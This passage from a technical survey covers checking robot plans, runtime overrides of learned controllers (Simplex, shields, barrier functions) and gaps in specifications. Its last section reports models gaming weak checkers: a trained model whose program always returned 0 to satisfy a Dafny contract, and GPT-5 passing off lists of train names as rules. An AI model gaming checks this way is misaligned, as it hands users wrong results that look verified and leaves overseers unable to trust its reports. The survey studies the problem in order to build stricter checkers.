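2. Nav2, a standard navigation program, turns the next movement into a series of waypoints on the current map of obstacles.
3. A program computes the robustness score of the waypoints. If it is not negative, the robot starts to drive.
4. If the score is negative, the robot keeps the steps that have already passed, and the language model plans again from the state they lead to.
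5. A monitor repeats the check with real measurements during the drive. If a problem requires a new plan, the monitor adds a fact such as "route 2 is blocked" to the planning problem.

If the courier's route to room 2 fails the check in step 7 of its original plan, the first six steps remain valid, so the new plan starts at the depot with parcel 1 delivered and parcel 2 aboard.

Nukapotula and colleagues tested the symbolic planner separately from the motion checks. These are its success rates with the open model Qwen3-32B, next to those of Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner:

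| Tasks | EvoPlan | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, everything known in advance | 90.3% | 100% |
| Household tasks with exploration, goal in different words from the domain model | 98.5% | 44.0% |
| Blocks World | 99.7% | 100% |
| Blocks World with misleading names | 74.0% | 100% |
| Blocks World, goal in different words from the domain model | 100% | 0% |

NL-PDDL, an earlier system that combines symbolic planning with a language model, solved 91% of the household tasks with mismatched words. EvoPlan solved every Blocks World problem when it used the newer model Gemma 4 31B.

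Fast Downward fails when a goal uses a term that the domain model doesn't contain, because no action can make that term true. EvoPlan first uses a language model to translate the goal's terms, but Fast Downward was given the untranslated goal. The comparison therefore shows that translating the goal is useful, but not that a language model plans better afterwards. The translation also becomes part of the trusted base. If the language model translated "chilled" as "washed", VAL would accept a plan that washes the apple and never cools it.

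The motion checks reduced the risk of collisions but did not eliminate it, because the robot can't control where people walk, even when its own path satisfies the formula. In five simulated factory deliveries among 9 to 15 pedestrians, the robot completed every route and collided once, when a dense group kept it from finding an acceptable new route in time. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

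The learned formula is also only a rough guide to danger. When Nukapotula and colleagues applied it to recordings from another simulator, it flagged 51.8% of contacts between robots and people, but also 22.3% of the periods without contact. Even a robot that always complied with the formula could therefore still touch someone.

Nukapotula and colleagues also ran the system on a real wheeled robot in an office. It completed six runs without contact, although the monitor once measured a distance of only 2.5 cm. These runs used a simple one-metre distance rule instead of the learned formula, and they present them as demonstrations, not as a measure of the success rate. The robot reacted to a person in about 0.2 seconds, but producing a new plan took 18 seconds.

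After a movement, EvoPlan assumes that the step had the effects specified in the domain model. NS-VLA tests some effects but doesn't check the path. *Decompose and Reorganize* (2026) combines checks before and after a step. Its system verifies the effects of each step, and if an object is out of reach, it reports the object and its position to the symbolic planner. When a cup sleeve lay beyond the left arm's reach, the planner added a step to regrasp it.

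### How a valid plan can still fail

The proof about skill contracts assumes that the robot perceives its starting state correctly. If the courier mistakes each parcel for the other in its camera images, it can execute every skill correctly and still deliver both to the wrong rooms. Checking preconditions before each step doesn't reveal the error if the check uses the same mistaken labels.

A correct measurement can also mislead if the robot takes it too early. In one test in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), the program recorded a success while a block was still falling at about 1.7 metres per second. The test should have required the goal to hold for 300 control steps, or 15 seconds (in temporal logic, "always, for 15 seconds"), but the program stopped at the first step that satisfied the goal.

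Other failures come from effects missing from the domain model. In another of that study's tasks, the robot's hand pushed a drawer closed while grasping an object, and no available skill could reopen the drawer from the arm's position. A planner can't predict this if the only effect of grasping in its domain model is that the object ends up in the hand. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) sets out formal conditions for a movement to achieve its task, which can also be used to test movements generated by an AI model. The paper acknowledges that a movement predicted to open a door can fail if someone has glued the door shut.

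Robots can learn the effects of their actions from experience, but learned rules have gaps too. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot learned symbolic rules from 160,000 random interactions with blocks. A planner that used only the most common outcome of each action solved 62.4% of problems created with one action and 22.3% of those created with five.

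Their full system also trains a neural network to predict where each block will end up, and it accepts a symbolic plan only if the predicted final positions are close enough to the goal. Of the accepted plans, 94.2% succeeded, so this is a useful filter but not a sound checker. *Lazy-MOSAIC* (2026) notes that several earlier systems used such predictions without verifying them.

Finally, a valid step may have no feasible motion from where the robot is. In EvoPlan's simulated search missions, the robot completed four of five attempts to find an object and three of five to find and inspect several. Every plan was valid, and the other attempts failed because the navigation program aborted a movement.

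### What replanning can recover

Small failure rates add up over a long plan. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (Du, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 51-step robot task, for which the same calculation gives 60%. If a skill such as picking up a container fails, the robot retries it.

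Retrying helps a great deal if the robot notices the failure and can still recover. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *u* the chance that it fails unnoticed or does permanent damage. In all other cases, the robot tries again. With unlimited attempts, the step eventually succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + *u*).

If *p* = 0.99 and *u* = 0, all 20 steps eventually succeed. If one failure in ten is unnoticed or permanent, *u* = 0.001 and the chance of completing the plan is about 98%. Real robots do worse when the cause of a failure persists. For example, a badly calibrated camera can spoil every attempt at the same grasp.

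Having the robot look again after each step also stops errors from accumulating. When Dogangun and colleagues let their robot observe the blocks and replan, success on five-action problems rose from 60% to 72%. Nearly all the gain came from replacing predicted positions with observed ones. Replanning rarely helped when the robot had never learned a rule for the action it needed. *Learning Task and Motion Plans from Real Demonstrations with Hybrid Flow Matching* (2026) reports that replanning after every action raised task completion by 13% overall, and from zero to 10–30% on the longest tasks.

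To recover, a system must also be able to return to earlier steps, but NS-VLA's pointer can't move back. If it advances to "close the drawer" while the bowl is still on the table, no remaining step puts the bowl inside. EvoPlan can add the missing step, but only if its description of the world shows that the bowl is on the table.

After some failures, a robot can no longer reach its goal. Du and colleagues test their planner on puzzles in which a robot can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so no plan exists if the goal requires it elsewhere. At best, a planner can then prove that the task has become impossible. A robot should therefore check most carefully just before an action it can't undo.

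Undoing an action doesn't undo a safety violation. Delivering parcel 2 is an "eventually" requirement, so a robot that fails at first can replan and still satisfy it later. "Never be in room 2 without the badge" is an "always" requirement, and a robot that enters without the badge has broken it even if it then leaves to fetch the badge. The system therefore has to enforce the badge rule before the robot enters the room.

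## Overriding a learned controller at run time

Keeping the courier out of room 2 is simple, because a robot without its badge can stay where it is. A vehicle at speed can't stop instantly, and shortly before a collision no command can prevent it. A component that overrides a learned controller therefore has to act while a safe command still exists.

### Braking before it is too late

Suppose a neural network is driving a delivery van towards a wall at 10 m/s. The brakes can slow the van by 5 m/s every second. A vehicle with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which here is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. A safety program checks the van ten times a second, so up to 0.1 s can pass before it brakes, and the van covers another 1 m in that time. The program therefore has to take over while the wall is at least 11 m away.

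*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes states that currently break no rule from safe states, from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. When the van is 5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is no longer safe. Whether a state is safe depends on the van's brakes as well as its position and speed.

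Such overrides also work with human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of how an F-16 moves, but it didn't need to work out why the aircraft was diving. Similarly, an override for a neural network doesn't need to analyse the network.

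### Simplex: switching to a fallback

The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues described in 2001, combines an unverified controller with a simple fallback controller and a switch. The fallback is proven to keep the system safe if it takes over early enough. Zheng and colleagues still recommend a Simplex-style layer for machines that use today's language and vision models.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define "early enough" exactly. Let *f*(*s*, *u*) be the state that follows state *s* after command *u*, and let *β*(*s*) be the fallback's command. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

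*f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) ∈ *R* for every *s* in *R*.

At each step, the switch passes on the learned command *u* if *f*(*s*, *u*) is in *R*, and otherwise uses *β*(*s*). Either way, a system in *R* stays in *R*, so one that starts there never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the learned controller outputs.

The van's fallback brakes as hard as it can, so *R* contains the states in which the wall is at least *v*²/10 away. Suppose the wall is 11.2 m away and the network considers two commands for the next 0.1 s:

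| Learned command | Distance left | New speed | Distance needed to stop | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10.20 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.00 m | passes it on |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.19 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m | brakes instead |

In the original design, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the other controller. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the network once the state is well inside *R*, or once a simulation predicts that the network won't trigger another switch to the fallback soon. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands, and a training program simulates their results and updates the network.

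In 10,000 runs with a simulated rover, the fallback took over in 456. Retraining the network while the fallback was in control also improved it. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs with an unrecoverable move fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

### Storing a checked way out

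Proving a fallback safe is difficult for a machine as complex as an aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking each escape plan as it comes up:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified fallback extends it to a sequence of commands that should leave the system safe for good, for example by bringing it to a halt.
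3. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, it replaces the stored sequence.
4. The system executes the next command of the stored sequence.

This is the plan-editing loop again, running many times during a journey. If the checker rejects a proposal or takes too long, the old sequence still works. The system therefore stays safe as long as it starts with a safe sequence and the checker never accepts an unsafe one.

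Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16s, with neural networks as the fallback. When three aircraft flew towards the same point, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With a checker that required 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. In a test with fifteen aircraft, the closest distance was just over 1,500 feet, and the aircraft kept apart by flying in a kind of roundabout that nobody had programmed.

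### Implementations that depart from the proof

An implementation can easily lose part of the guarantee. To guard against this, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural network and its fallback in isolated parts of one computer, so that a crash or cyber-attack on the network's side could not disable the fallback. The fallback also takes over if the network's output arrives too late.

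The design was tested on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor computes an instability score, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over when the score reaches 1 and returns control to the learned controller when the score drops below 0.1.

The proof requires the monitor to predict the next state, but Nesti and colleagues had it check only the current one because computing time was short. A bad command could therefore push the pendulum out of the region before the fallback reacts. They point out that the true region is larger than their estimate and that this failure never occurred in their tests, which is good evidence for this pendulum but not a proof.

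In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. They simulated the fallback about 1.19 million times to estimate the recoverable region. From every state in that region, the fallback kept the robot within 0.681 m of the path.

They then made a network unsafe by stopping its training early. On a simulated route with square corners, the robot strayed up to 2.753 m under this network alone. With Simplex, it strayed up to 0.936 m, which was within the 1 m limit but more than 25 cm above the predicted maximum. The prediction was too low because the million simulations had not covered such sharp turns.

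### Shields: computing every safe state

Simplex starts with one fallback controller and identifies the states from which that controller can recover. A shield can identify all the states from which at least one sequence of actions keeps the system safe, provided the model has a finite number of states.

Let Post(*s*, *a*) be the set of all states that might follow action *a* in state *s*. The computation starts with *W*₀, the set of all states that break no rule, and repeatedly removes the states that have no safe way forward:

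*W*ₖ₊₁ = {*s* in *W*ₖ : some action *a* has Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*ₖ}.

The procedure ends when a round removes no states, leaving a set *W*. In state *s*, the shield permits action *a* exactly when Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in *W*. The last round removed nothing, so at least one action is permitted. The learned controller can choose any permitted action, and every possible outcome of that action is also in *W*. A system that starts in *W* therefore never leaves it, and no state in *W* breaks a rule.

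The shield also blocks no more than it has to. If round *k* removes a state, no choice of actions from that state can guarantee safety for the next *k* steps.

For a small example, divide the van's road into cells. In each step, the van can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then it moves. At speed 2 with no free cell ahead, even braking to speed 1 hits the wall, so the first round removes that state. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking leads to exactly the state just removed, so the second round removes this one too. Now suppose the van is moving at speed 2 with five free cells ahead:

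| Action | Next speed | Free cells left | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 2 | blocks |
| Hold speed | 2 | 3 | permits |
| Brake | 1 | 4 | permits |

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe two ways to apply a shield. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from, much like the token masks for language models. A post-shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces any forbidden choice. Their software computes shields automatically, but someone has to supply the model. The method is practical only for small state spaces because it examines every state separately.

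### Control barrier functions: the smallest change

Simplex replaces the learned command completely. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Write *F*(*x*, *u*) for the rate at which the state changes under command *u*, and *u*ₗ for the learned command. At each moment, a program solves

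minimize ‖*u* − *u*ₗ‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · *F*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*), with *u* within the machine's limits.

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which *h* changes. The positive constant *α* sets how fast the system may approach the edge. If *h*(0) is not negative and the inequality always holds, then *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)*e*^(−*αt*). So *h* never becomes negative, and the system stays in the safe region.

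For the van, let *d* be the distance to the wall and *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, leaving out the 0.1 s delay for simplicity. The distance shrinks at rate *v*, and the speed changes at rate *u*, so *h* changes at rate −*v* − *vu*/5. With *α* = 1 per second and *v* = 10 m/s, the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ *h*/2 − 5.

Suppose the network wants to hold its speed, so *u*ₗ = 0. Each row of this table is a separate situation at 10 m/s:

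| Distance to wall | *h* | Upper limit on *u* | Command sent to the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | hold speed |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² | hold speed |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | brake gently |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | brake fully |

The van slows smoothly, but it starts braking well before the 11 m at which Simplex would step in. A larger *α* delays the intervention, so with *α* = 5 the van could still hold its speed at 15 m. The method also minimizes only the change it makes at each moment, so many small corrections could slow the journey more than a single late, firm correction would.

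In this example, full braking always satisfies the inequality as long as *h* isn't negative. But with several obstacles, one inequality may require steering left while another requires steering right. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the problem can then have no solution while the machine is moving, which is one reason to store a checked sequence.

### When the brakes are weaker than the model says

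Suppose the road is wet and the van can brake at only 4 m/s². It now needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to brake, plus 1 m for the delay, so the 11 m margin is too short. If the van starts braking 10 m from the wall, it hits the wall at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 10), or about 4.5 m/s.

None of the three mechanisms prevents this, because the recoverable region, the shield's list of possible next states and the barrier function all use the figure of 5 m/s². The proofs are still correct, but they apply to a van that can brake harder than this one.

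A cautious designer could assume 4 m/s² all the time. The override would then step in 2.5 m earlier, and on a dry road the van would stop that much further from the wall than necessary. More generally, a model can include a range of possible disturbances, and the checker can require safety under all of them. The computation can be fast. Mehmood and colleagues took about 2 milliseconds to compute all the positions that seven simulated robots might reach with small random disturbances at every step.

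Someone still has to choose the range. If the range includes complete brake failure at any step, the shield will never let the van set off towards the wall. Similarly, no plan could guarantee the courier's delivery through a door that might jam.

### Accepting a small risk

Probabilistic shields permit actions whose risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability that the system eventually breaks a rule if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits every action with a risk of at most *δ*. If no action meets this limit, it permits only the least risky one.

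Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole journey, because small risks add up over many actions, as the errors of a learned plan checker do.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore gives each step *t* its own risk limit *εₜ*, and the limits must add up to at most the total permitted risk *ε*. For a journey of 100 steps with a total risk of 5%, each step could have a limit of 0.05%. The system trains one controller to do the task and a backup only to stay safe. The shield accepts a task action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup is below *εₜ*. Any violation after an accepted action counts against that action's limit, so these risks add up to at most *ε*. The backup's own risk from the starting state must also fit within the total.

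Equal limits are usually too cautious, because most steps use little of their share. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore keep a running budget and subtract only the risk each step takes. They compared this with ProbShield, an earlier method that also assumes known probabilities and divides the remaining risk among the possible next states. ProbShield permits the best safe behaviour in theory, but its many extra choices make training harder. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four test environments. Both methods met their safety targets to within measurement error, although RECREG's measured safety in one environment was 95.1%, below its 96% target.

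### Learning the probabilities from data

Designers rarely know the exact probabilities, but they can estimate them from trials. If a manoeuvre succeeds in all of 100 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from zero to 3.6%. If it succeeds in all of 1,000 trials, the upper limit falls to 0.37%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such intervals. At every step, the shield assumes the worst probabilities the intervals allow. If all the intervals contain the true values, the risk of a violation stays below the chosen limit. In their experiments, they made the intervals wide enough to contain all the true values with 95% confidence. This confidence in the model is separate from the limit on the risk, which is guaranteed only if the model is right.

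Even a huge number of trials can't show that an outcome never happens. The method must therefore be given either the set of possible outcomes or a lower bound on the probability of any possible outcome.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with shields that used the simple estimates. With small and moderate amounts of data, the simple shields often missed the required safety level, while the robust ones met it. Each measurement used only 15 test runs, too few to confirm a very low risk, so the proof is more convincing than the measurements. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required level.

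RECREG can also work without known probabilities. Its model-based version estimates them by counting outcomes. The number of trials it needs for each combination of state and action grows in proportion to

(*H*/*ε*′)² × *S* × log(*AS*/*δ*),

where *H* is the number of steps it looks ahead, *ε*′ the permitted error, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *δ* the chance that the estimates are too far off. For 10 steps, an error of 1%, 100 states, 4 actions and *δ* = 5%, this comes to about 900 million, ignoring a constant factor. The trials have to include dangerous actions, so in practice most of them would have to take place in a simulator.

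RECREG's model-free version skips the probabilities and learns the risk of each action directly. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that its estimates eventually become correct, but a user can't tell from the proof whether they are correct yet. A third variant uses a neural network to predict what will happen from images, and its safety depends on how accurate those predictions are.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes ProSh, a shield that limits the controller's expected penalty, which might be one point for every moment spent in a forbidden area. The shield relies on a neural network, called the critic, to estimate the lowest penalty still achievable after each action. If the controller's proposed action would exceed the limit, the shield randomly substitutes the safest known action just often enough to bring the expected penalty down to the limit. For example,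 if the proposed action has an expected penalty of 20, the safest action has one of 5 and the limit is 10, the shield substitutes the safest action two-thirds of the time (ignoring the discounting of later penalties).

If the critic's largest error is Δ, the expected cost is at most

*d* + 2Δ/(1 − *γ*),

where *d* is the budget and *γ* sets how much future costs count. With *d* = 10, *γ* = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 30, three times the budget. Nobody usually knows the largest error of a neural network, so the formula mainly shows how much depends on the critic. A bound on the average also permits bad individual runs. A controller that causes one accident in half its runs and none in the others has an expected cost of 0.5.

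The methods therefore offer quite different kinds of assurance:

| Method | What has to be right | What it then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, ordinary shields, control barrier functions | the model, including the range of disturbances | no violation |
| RECREG with known probabilities | the probabilities | a limit on the risk of a violation |
| Robust shielding, model-based RECREG | the sampling method and its assumptions | the same kind of limit, with a stated confidence |
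| Model-free RECREG | a learned estimate of risk | a limit on the risk, once the estimate is accurate |
| ProSh | a learned estimate of cost | a limit on the average cost, plus an allowance for error |

### Intervening too often

An override that triggers too early can cancel the benefit of the learned controller. On the route with square corners, Jäger and colleagues' fully trained network averaged 0.730 m/s but exceeded the allowed distance from the path. With Simplex, it stayed within the limit but averaged only 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the fallback alone (0.490 m/s). A conventional controller averaged 0.949 m/s and also stayed within the limit, so learning brought no advantage on this route.

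Much of the delay came from a rule that kept the fallback in control for at least 12.45 seconds each time it took over, the longest it had needed to settle in simulation. On a gently curving route, the override hardly interfered, and the trained network kept its full speed. Jäger and colleagues suggest a more flexible waiting time and a better estimate of the recoverable region.

A more precise check can also reduce unnecessary interventions. When four simulated F-16s crossed paths, the neural networks alone sent them on long detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With stored sequences and a 1,500-foot rule, the aircraft flew much straighter and came no closer than 1,600 feet. Robust shields also become less restrictive as they receive more data.

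A shield's estimate of risk also depends on whose behaviour it considers. Goodall and Belardinelli criticize an earlier method, Recovery RL, for judging an action by how the whole system currently behaves, including its task controller, because this can rule out actions from which a good backup could easily recover. RECREG instead judges actions by the backup's behaviour alone.

### Controllers that rely on the shield

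A controller trained with a shield may never learn to avoid danger, because the shield always overrides dangerous commands first. Phan and colleagues tested this by training neural networks to balance a pendulum with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). In one version, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable command during training, and the network learned from the replacement. They tested the network from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run at the first unrecoverable command. Every run ended this way, after an average of about 15 steps out of a possible 500. Training with random safe commands as replacements gave equally bad results.

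In another version, the network received a large penalty for each unrecoverable command it proposed, even though the command was never carried out. This network proposed no unrecoverable commands in the 1,000 tests. The difference probably arose because the first network had never received any sign that its proposals were bad.

RECREG uses a similar remedy. It assigns a value of zero to every blocked action, which makes permitted actions with a positive expected reward more attractive. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that without such a correction, a controller can get stuck proposing unsafe actions with a high expected reward.

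A controller can rely on the shield without invalidating the safety proof, as long as the shield stays on and its model is right. But if the controller constantly pushes against the limit, any error in the shield's model has more chances to cause harm. Training with penalties reduces that risk, but the shield is still necessary because the retrained rover had 8 unrecoverable runs.

### Safe systems that never finish

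A van that never leaves the depot will not hit a wall, just as a checker that rejects everything is sound.

Some trained systems come close to this. On two navigation tasks in the ProSh experiments, the rival method PPO-Saute always stayed within its cost limit but earned almost no reward. ProSh earned more and kept its average cost within the limit, although on one task the variation between training runs extended above it.

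Staying in the fallback for too long can even be harmful. Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can make blood sugar dangerously low, and the device can't remove insulin it has already given, so its fallback switches the pump off. But without insulin the patient's blood sugar would eventually rise too high, so control has to return to the network.

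Mehmood and colleagues prove that the learned controller is never overridden if every command it gives can be followed by a safe sequence of commands, the fallback always finds such a sequence, and the checker accepts every safe sequence. The theorem doesn't show that the controller will complete its task.

After braking, a vehicle may need a different route to complete its task. Phan and colleagues' rover turns in a random safe direction and drives until the network can take over again. For a delivery van, a symbolic planner above the controller could plan a new route, as in EvoPlan, while the override continues to check every command.

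## When the specification leaves something out

Checkers, frozen contracts, token masks and shields enforce only the requirements that somebody has written down. Gaps in the specification become more dangerous when a learned model is used to improve a plan, program or proof, because the easiest improvements often sacrifice something the specification doesn't mention.

Let *A* be the set of programs that the checker accepts, and let *B* be the smaller set of programs that also do what their users want. An optimizer looks for the program in *A* that scores best on its objective. If that program scores better than every program in *B*, it can't be in *B*. A weak optimizer may miss it and return a program that happens to be in *B*, but a stronger one is more likely to find it. This happened in the courier example, where the specification left out the badge rule and skipping the badge saved a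 step.

### How a sorting routine can cheat

Suppose a model has to speed up a sorting routine, and the specification requires only that the result be in ascending order. Returning an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. It is also about as fast as a program can be. An engineer who notices the problem can add requirements one at a time. For the input 2, 1, 1, these wrong results still pass:

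| Requirements so far | Wrong result that passes |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | the empty list |
| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also no numbers that aren't in the input | 2, 2, 2 |
| Also every number that is in the input | 1, 2, 2 |
| Also the same number of copies of each | none |

A sorting specification needs to require only ascending order and the right number of copies of each item. These two conditions allow exactly one result for a list of numbers, but they can allow several when customers are sorted by surname, because two people called Smith can appear in either order.

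Even a specification that determines a program's result usually leaves open how the program computes it. Limits on running time and memory are common omissions. The missing time limits explain why so many of AxDafny's verified solutions were too slow for the original tests. Without a memory limit, a program can save time by storing every answer it computes, but it may eventually run out of memory.

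Information leaks are harder to notice. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the stored one and always checks every character. A faster version stops at the first mismatch. Both versions return the same answers, so a model could prove them equal. But the faster version takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right, and an attacker who can measure the difference can find the password one character at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while trying every possible password could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

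Side effects are also easy to leave out of a specification. If the specification covers only the value a function returns, a faster version can skip writing to the security log and still pass verification. Most omissions produce no warning, but Dafny catches one kind. A Dafny method may change existing objects in memory only if its contract lists them, so the verifier rejects the program if the author forgets to list an object that the method changes.

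### Training against a checker

A model has only a few chances to find a gap in a specification when it answers a single request, but it has thousands during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn specification gaming, which means satisfying a specification as written without achieving its purpose.

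In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks adapted from programming problems. The reward was 1 if a program verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the contract or used Dafny's commands for skipping a proof also received 0. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Since the reward for compiling alone was only 0.1, at least 53% of the trained model's programs must have verified.

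Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks. In one, about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program always returned 0. A user who relied on that program's proof would get wrong answers. In another, about the area of a farm, the contract contained a function that computed the right answer, *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1, and the program called it. That program is correct, but the model earned full reward without having to work anything out. Five tasks are too few to show how common either problem was.

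To find better tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark. Tan kept the 1,149 that were not too easy and whose contracts seemed faithful and gave away little of the answer. The discarded tasks therefore include some that were sound but easy. With the tasks Tan kept, a model of the same size peaked at an average reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

Flawed tasks can have a large influence on training because of the way the algorithm learns. It compares attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when all of them score the same. If each attempt verifies with probability *p* and otherwise earns nothing, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is

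1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

The algorithm has a 99% chance of learning from a task in a given round if the model's success rate *p* is 50%, but only an 8% chance if *p* is 1%. A weak contract can turn a nearly impossible task into one that the model solves half the time, so the algorithm learns from it in almost every round.

Tan also trained a 30-billion-parameter model that saw Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts per task. Training raised the share of tasks it verified from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis presents this result alongside the smaller model's 9.7%, but the 9.7% is an average reward after one attempt, so the difference doesn't show how much the error messages helped. They probably helped little directly, since 87 of the 90 successes in a sample of logs came on the first attempt.

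*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly, through a controlled experiment, that a weak checker can cause gaming. In each task, the model is given descriptions of trains and must find a rule that separates those going east from those going west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the task, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5 sometimes disguised such a list as a rule by naming one car from each eastbound train.

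Helff and colleagues closed this gap by renaming all the trains and cars before checking the answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They then trained two copies of one model, changing only whether the checker renamed things first. The copy trained with the simple checker increasingly wrote answers that failed after renaming, while the copy trained with the stricter one hardly ever did. Building the stricter checker didn't require knowing the right rule, only that the right rule can't depend on names.

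More reasoning effort can also make gaming worse. GPT-5 mini took no such shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

### Misstated theorems

A theorem's statement may also differ from what its author meant, and Lean's kernel can't detect this. Lean's arithmetic is a common cause. For the whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so "*a* − *b* + *b* = *a*" is false for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Lean also defines any number divided by 0 as 0.

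Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such problems in five collections of theorems that researchers use to test provers. Their program flags suspicious patterns, and for some faults it also produces a proof, for example a counterexample to the theorem:

| Collection | Versions | Statements | Warnings | Proved faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
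| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

These numbers are not error rates, because the same theorem can appear in several versions and set off several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. For example, the statement may rule out division by zero in a way the program doesn't detect. Half of the proved faults (199) are axioms in ProverBench, claims that a prover can cite without proving them.

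Some faults in a theorem's statement make it impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been proved faulty and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. These faults make provers look weaker than they are, but they don't give anyone false confidence in a finished proof.

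Statements that are too weak are more dangerous because they can be proved. The worst are vacuous, with conditions that nothing can satisfy. The Lean version of one CombiBench problem, about the smallest period of a repeating sequence, assumed that no smaller number was a period. But zero always counts as a period, so the assumptions contradicted each other, and a prover can derive any conclusion from a contradiction.

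A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign that the specification leaves something out. The AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of a Lean version of Erdős problem 124, and people noticed only afterwards that this version was weaker than the problem the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended.

### Testing whether a specification is too weak

Verification shows that a program does only what its specification allows, but not how much else the specification allows. For example, the postcondition `ensures true` allows everything, so every program satisfies it.

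Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, train models to write stronger specifications for existing Dafny programs. Their method runs the program on an input, replaces the output with a wrong one and tests whether the specification rejects the pair. One example program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. These are four of its tests:

| Input | Real output | Wrong output |
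|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| empty list | −1 | 99 |

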